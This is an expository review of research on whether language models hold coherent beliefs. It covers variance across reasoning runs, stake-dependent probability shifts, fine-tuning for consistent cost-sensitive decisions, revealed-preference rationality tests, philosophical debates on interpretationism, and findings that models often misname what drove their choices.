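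A weak model's answers may also vary together without the model combining the facts about a patient into an overall estimate. For example, old age and high blood pressure may push all the answers in the same direction. A single hidden number would then still predict the answers to some extent.

### The model or one run of it

Models usually reason before they answer, and they generate text partly at random, so a model may reason differently and reach different conclusions in two runs from the same prompt. Wilder asks whether the beliefs belong to the trained model, the model with a particular set of instructions, or the model with a whole conversation in its context. If someone gets a model to play several personas that act very differently, it may be better to think of the model as a platform for several agents than as one agent with incoherent beliefs.

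Smolin and Wilder measured how much the runs differ. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases from each domain, sampling five pieces of reasoning per case without asking for a number. They then continued each piece five times by asking for a probability. Typically, about half the variance in a model's answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If the answers had a standard deviation of 0.10, for example, the variation between pieces of reasoning and the variation among answers that followed the same reasoning would each have a standard deviation of about 0.07.

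A further test used answers that followed one piece of reasoning to predict answers that followed another. The predictions were still better than chance, so runs of the same model tend to have similar beliefs. The predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when all the answers followed the same reasoning.

A belief inferred from separate runs is therefore at best one the runs share, and an observer who wants to predict one run should query that run. Even repeated queries to that run won't give a unique number, because half of the variance in the answers remains after the reasoning is fixed.

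### Stated beliefs that change with the stakes

Suppose a model gives a student a 5% chance of dropping out, then offers support that is worthwhile only if the chance is above 9%. It may have raised its estimate when given the consequences of a mistake, or it may have kept its estimate and weighed those consequences incorrectly. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Khurram Yamin and four colleagues distinguish these failures by asking the model for the probability again when it makes the decision.

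Acting when the event doesn't happen has a cost *c*_FP, for a false positive, and holding back when it does happen has a cost *c*_FN, for a false negative. If the probability of the event is *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*_FP and holding back has an expected cost of *p* × *c*_FN. These are equal at

*p*\* = *c*_FP / (*c*_FP + *c*_FN),

so the model should act when *p* is at least *p*\*. Here, unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 0.09.

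The researchers first average the model's five answers to a prompt that contains only the evidence. In a new conversation, they give the model the same evidence along with the costs and ask for both a probability and a decision. This prompt omits the earlier answers and the threshold. If the new probability differs from the earlier average, the model's stated belief has changed even though the evidence has not. If the decision doesn't fit the new probability, the model has misapplied the costs.

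The experiment combined 200 cases from 20 public datasets, on subjects such as finance, medicine and education, with five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing the decision, including insurance, trading and betting. It tested six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, the kind an organisation might run on its own computers.

A stated probability may also change because of noise. If each answer has a standard deviation of 0.10, a single answer will differ from the mean of five others by about 0.09 on average, even if the underlying belief is stable. The researchers therefore estimated how much the answers would change from noise alone and reported the change beyond that amount.

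When the models answered without reasoning first, this excess was between 0.16 and 0.24, and between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer. With step-by-step reasoning, such contradictions occurred in only 5 to 8% of cases for Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen models, but they were still much more common for the smaller models.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples of the task. The target for each case was the model's own average probability, together with the action that this probability and the costs required. They never used the true outcomes as targets.

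When models answered directly, those fine-tuned to do so contradicted themselves less often than the untrained ones in every comparison. The excess movement in the fine-tuned models' probabilities fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. Models fine-tuned to reason step by step made the most consistent decisions overall. On familiar descriptions, the three stronger models in this group misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases.

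The two improvements transferred differently. Models fine-tuned to answer directly applied the costs almost as well in subjects absent from their training, but less well when the decision was described in a new way. When training had included nothing similar to a description, they still contradicted their stated probabilities in 16 to 43% of cases. On such descriptions, three of the models fine-tuned to reason did worse than they had when they reasoned without fine-tuning. The improvement in keeping the stated probability steady carried over better to new descriptions than to new subjects. For direct answers, a new description increased the excess movement by at most 0.02, but a new subject made it two to three times as large.

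This suggests that the models learned something about particular descriptions as well as a general rule. The training also did not push them to become more accurate. If a model believes that every student has a 90% chance of dropping out, training on its own beliefs teaches it to keep saying so and to act accordingly. The model may also have learned only to report the same number whatever the costs are, without its belief becoming any steadier.

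A probability also isn't enough to make a decision without knowing how bad each possible mistake would be. In half of the cases, the researchers withheld this information for one or both mistakes and replaced it with irrelevant details of similar length. Untrained models that answered directly identified what was missing, if anything, in only 11 to 43% of cases. After training for this task, every model that answered directly was correct in at least 85%.

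### Tests that need only choices

All of these experiments use stated probabilities. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes three checks on a model's rationality, two of which use only the model's choices.

Savage's axioms cover every act that an agent might consider, so a finite list of choices cannot establish that a model obeys them. Andrews instead uses theorems about finite sets of answers. Each theorem gives a condition that the answers meet if and only if some probability, some utility function or both could account for them. Andrews also gives a penalty for violating each condition. Developers could report the penalty as a test score or use it in training without knowing the correct answers.

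The check based on de Finetti's theorem uses the probabilities a model states. Its penalty is the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee per unit staked, which is 0.2 for the forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.8. The check detects every violation of the probability axioms among the tested events, but it doesn't measure how the model uses those probabilities.

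Afriat's theorem concerns purchases. Suppose a model has 10 dollars to spend on apples and bread. When an apple costs 1 dollar and a loaf costs 2, it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. When the prices are swapped, it buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each time, the other basket would have cost only 8 dollars. The two choices therefore imply opposite preferences, and no utility function that always values having more can explain both. The penalty is the fraction by which both budgets would have to shrink for the conflict to disappear, which is 0.2 here.

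Federico Echenique and Kota Saito's theorem brings in beliefs. The model spends its money on claims that each pay 1 dollar in one state. Suppose it has 8 dollars to spend each time:

| Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry-day claim | Rain claims bought | Dry-day claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The theorem assumes that an extra dollar is never worth more to the model when it has more dollars. If such a model maximises expected utility, it would buy more rain claims than dry-day claims at twice the price only if it thought rain at least twice as likely as a dry day. It would buy more dry-day claims than rain claims at equal prices only if it thought a dry day at least as likely as rain. No probability of rain fits both choices. The choices still pass Afriat's check because the second set of claims would have cost 11 dollars at the first prices, more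 than the model had to spend, so its first choice reveals no preference between the two sets.

Because the check ignores what the model says, a model could fail it even if its stated probabilities added up perfectly.

Andrews proposes these checks but does not run them on a model. Yiting Chen and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-3.5 came very close to satisfying Afriat's condition, but they used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, which makes violations harder to find. Andrews knows of no published test of Echenique and Saito's condition on language models.

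If a model's answers pass one of these checks, no other test of those answers can show that the model violates that standard of rationality, though its answers to new questions might. Passing requires only that some suitable probability or utility exists. The forecaster in the Atacama Desert who expects rain every morning could pass all three checks, and so could a model that consistently spends its user's money on things that harm him. Andrews mentions work by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues in which larger models largely satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had unappealing goals. The penalties would therefore have to supplement other tests and training methods.

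The choice of axioms also affects what a model would learn. A developer who penalised a model for departing from expected utility would discourage it from choosing as Ellsberg's bettor does, although some people might want a system facing real uncertainty to avoid unknown odds. Andrews points to similar tests for weaker axioms that allow such choices or let utility depend on the state. He also recommends giving the model a single role for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that its answers in different roles should agree.

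### Whether prediction establishes belief

Interpretationism, as Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman put it, holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, contrast a similar view with the idea that models resemble printing presses, which pass on information that people have created. If interpretationism is right, Smolin and Wilder's results are direct evidence that strong models have beliefs, at least about cases like the ones they studied.

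Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Wilder holds that a system has beliefs only if we can predict it by treating it as at least somewhat rational and as believing what it ought to believe, given its purposes and information. He accepts that predictability alone is not enough, since we can predict a clock very accurately without supposing that it believes anything. This test requires a standard of rationality that neither people nor models fully meet, so an interpretationist also has to decide how much failure to tolerate.

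Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that models have beliefs. A medical calculator might add up points for age and blood pressure, convert the total into a probability, and recommend screening above whatever threshold the user sets. One hidden number would predict its answers perfectly, but few people would say that the calculator believes the patient is ill. An interpretationist could reply that the calculator performs only one task, whereas a single strong model passes the test in medicine, a social game and scientific forecasting. The sceptic can answer that performing more tasks does not make a calculation a belief.

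Another kind of sceptic accepts that rationality matters but denies that models are rational. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue that thinkers are rational by nature, and that ChatGPT doesn't respond correctly to its evidence and therefore isn't a thinker. Their claim about evidence could become false as models improve. Smolin and Wilder's main test doesn't settle whether the claim is true, because all of a model's answers could fit one belief that is badly out of line with the evidence.

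Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. Herrmann and Levinstein require that a model use a belief to produce its behaviour, which is also a condition on what happens inside the model. Smolin and Wilder's hidden number is the observer's estimate, and its success does not show that any single quantity inside the model plays this role. Smolin and Wilder think behavioural tests can still help researchers specify what to look for inside.

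If a model has something like beliefs and priorities, it may not be able to report them well. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four model families, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, choose between pairs of options and name the attribute that mattered most. In one theme, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The other themes were public policy and software.

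Freedman and Toni fitted a weight for each attribute from a model's earlier choices. Suppose two drugs differ only in efficacy, which has a weight of 2, and safety, which has a weight of 1.5. If drug A is one level better on efficacy but two levels worse on safety, efficacy adds 2 in favour of A and safety adds 3 in favour of B. The predicted choice is B, with safety as the main reason, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

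These predictions matched 80.4% of the models' choices in new problems, but the attribute a model named matched the main reason inferred from its behaviour only 61.0% of the time. Mismatches occurred in 42% of cases when the two largest contributions were nearly equal, compared with 11% when one was clearly larger. Still, the models weren't naming attributes at random. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the symmetry of the drug's packaging, the models almost never named the symmetry.

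To test whether the attribute inferred from the model's behaviour or the one the model named better explained its choices, they took 314 cases where the two differed and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute. This is better evidence than the mismatch alone, because it doesn't rely only on how well the fitted weights describe the model. However, the cases come from only three combinations of model and theme.

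Freedman and Toni call what they found "superficial belief", after Eric Schwitzgebel's view that belief depends on stable patterns in outward behaviour rather than on what a system is made of. They claim only a weak form of it because the priorities they inferred vary with the order of the prompt and come from artificial choices between two options.

Freedman and Toni's results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that one stated probability is a good guide to a strong model's decisions. Smolin and Wilder asked how likely an event was, while Freedman and Toni asked why a model chose an option. A model may give a probability that fits all its decisions about a patient and still be wrong about which symptom led it to that probability.
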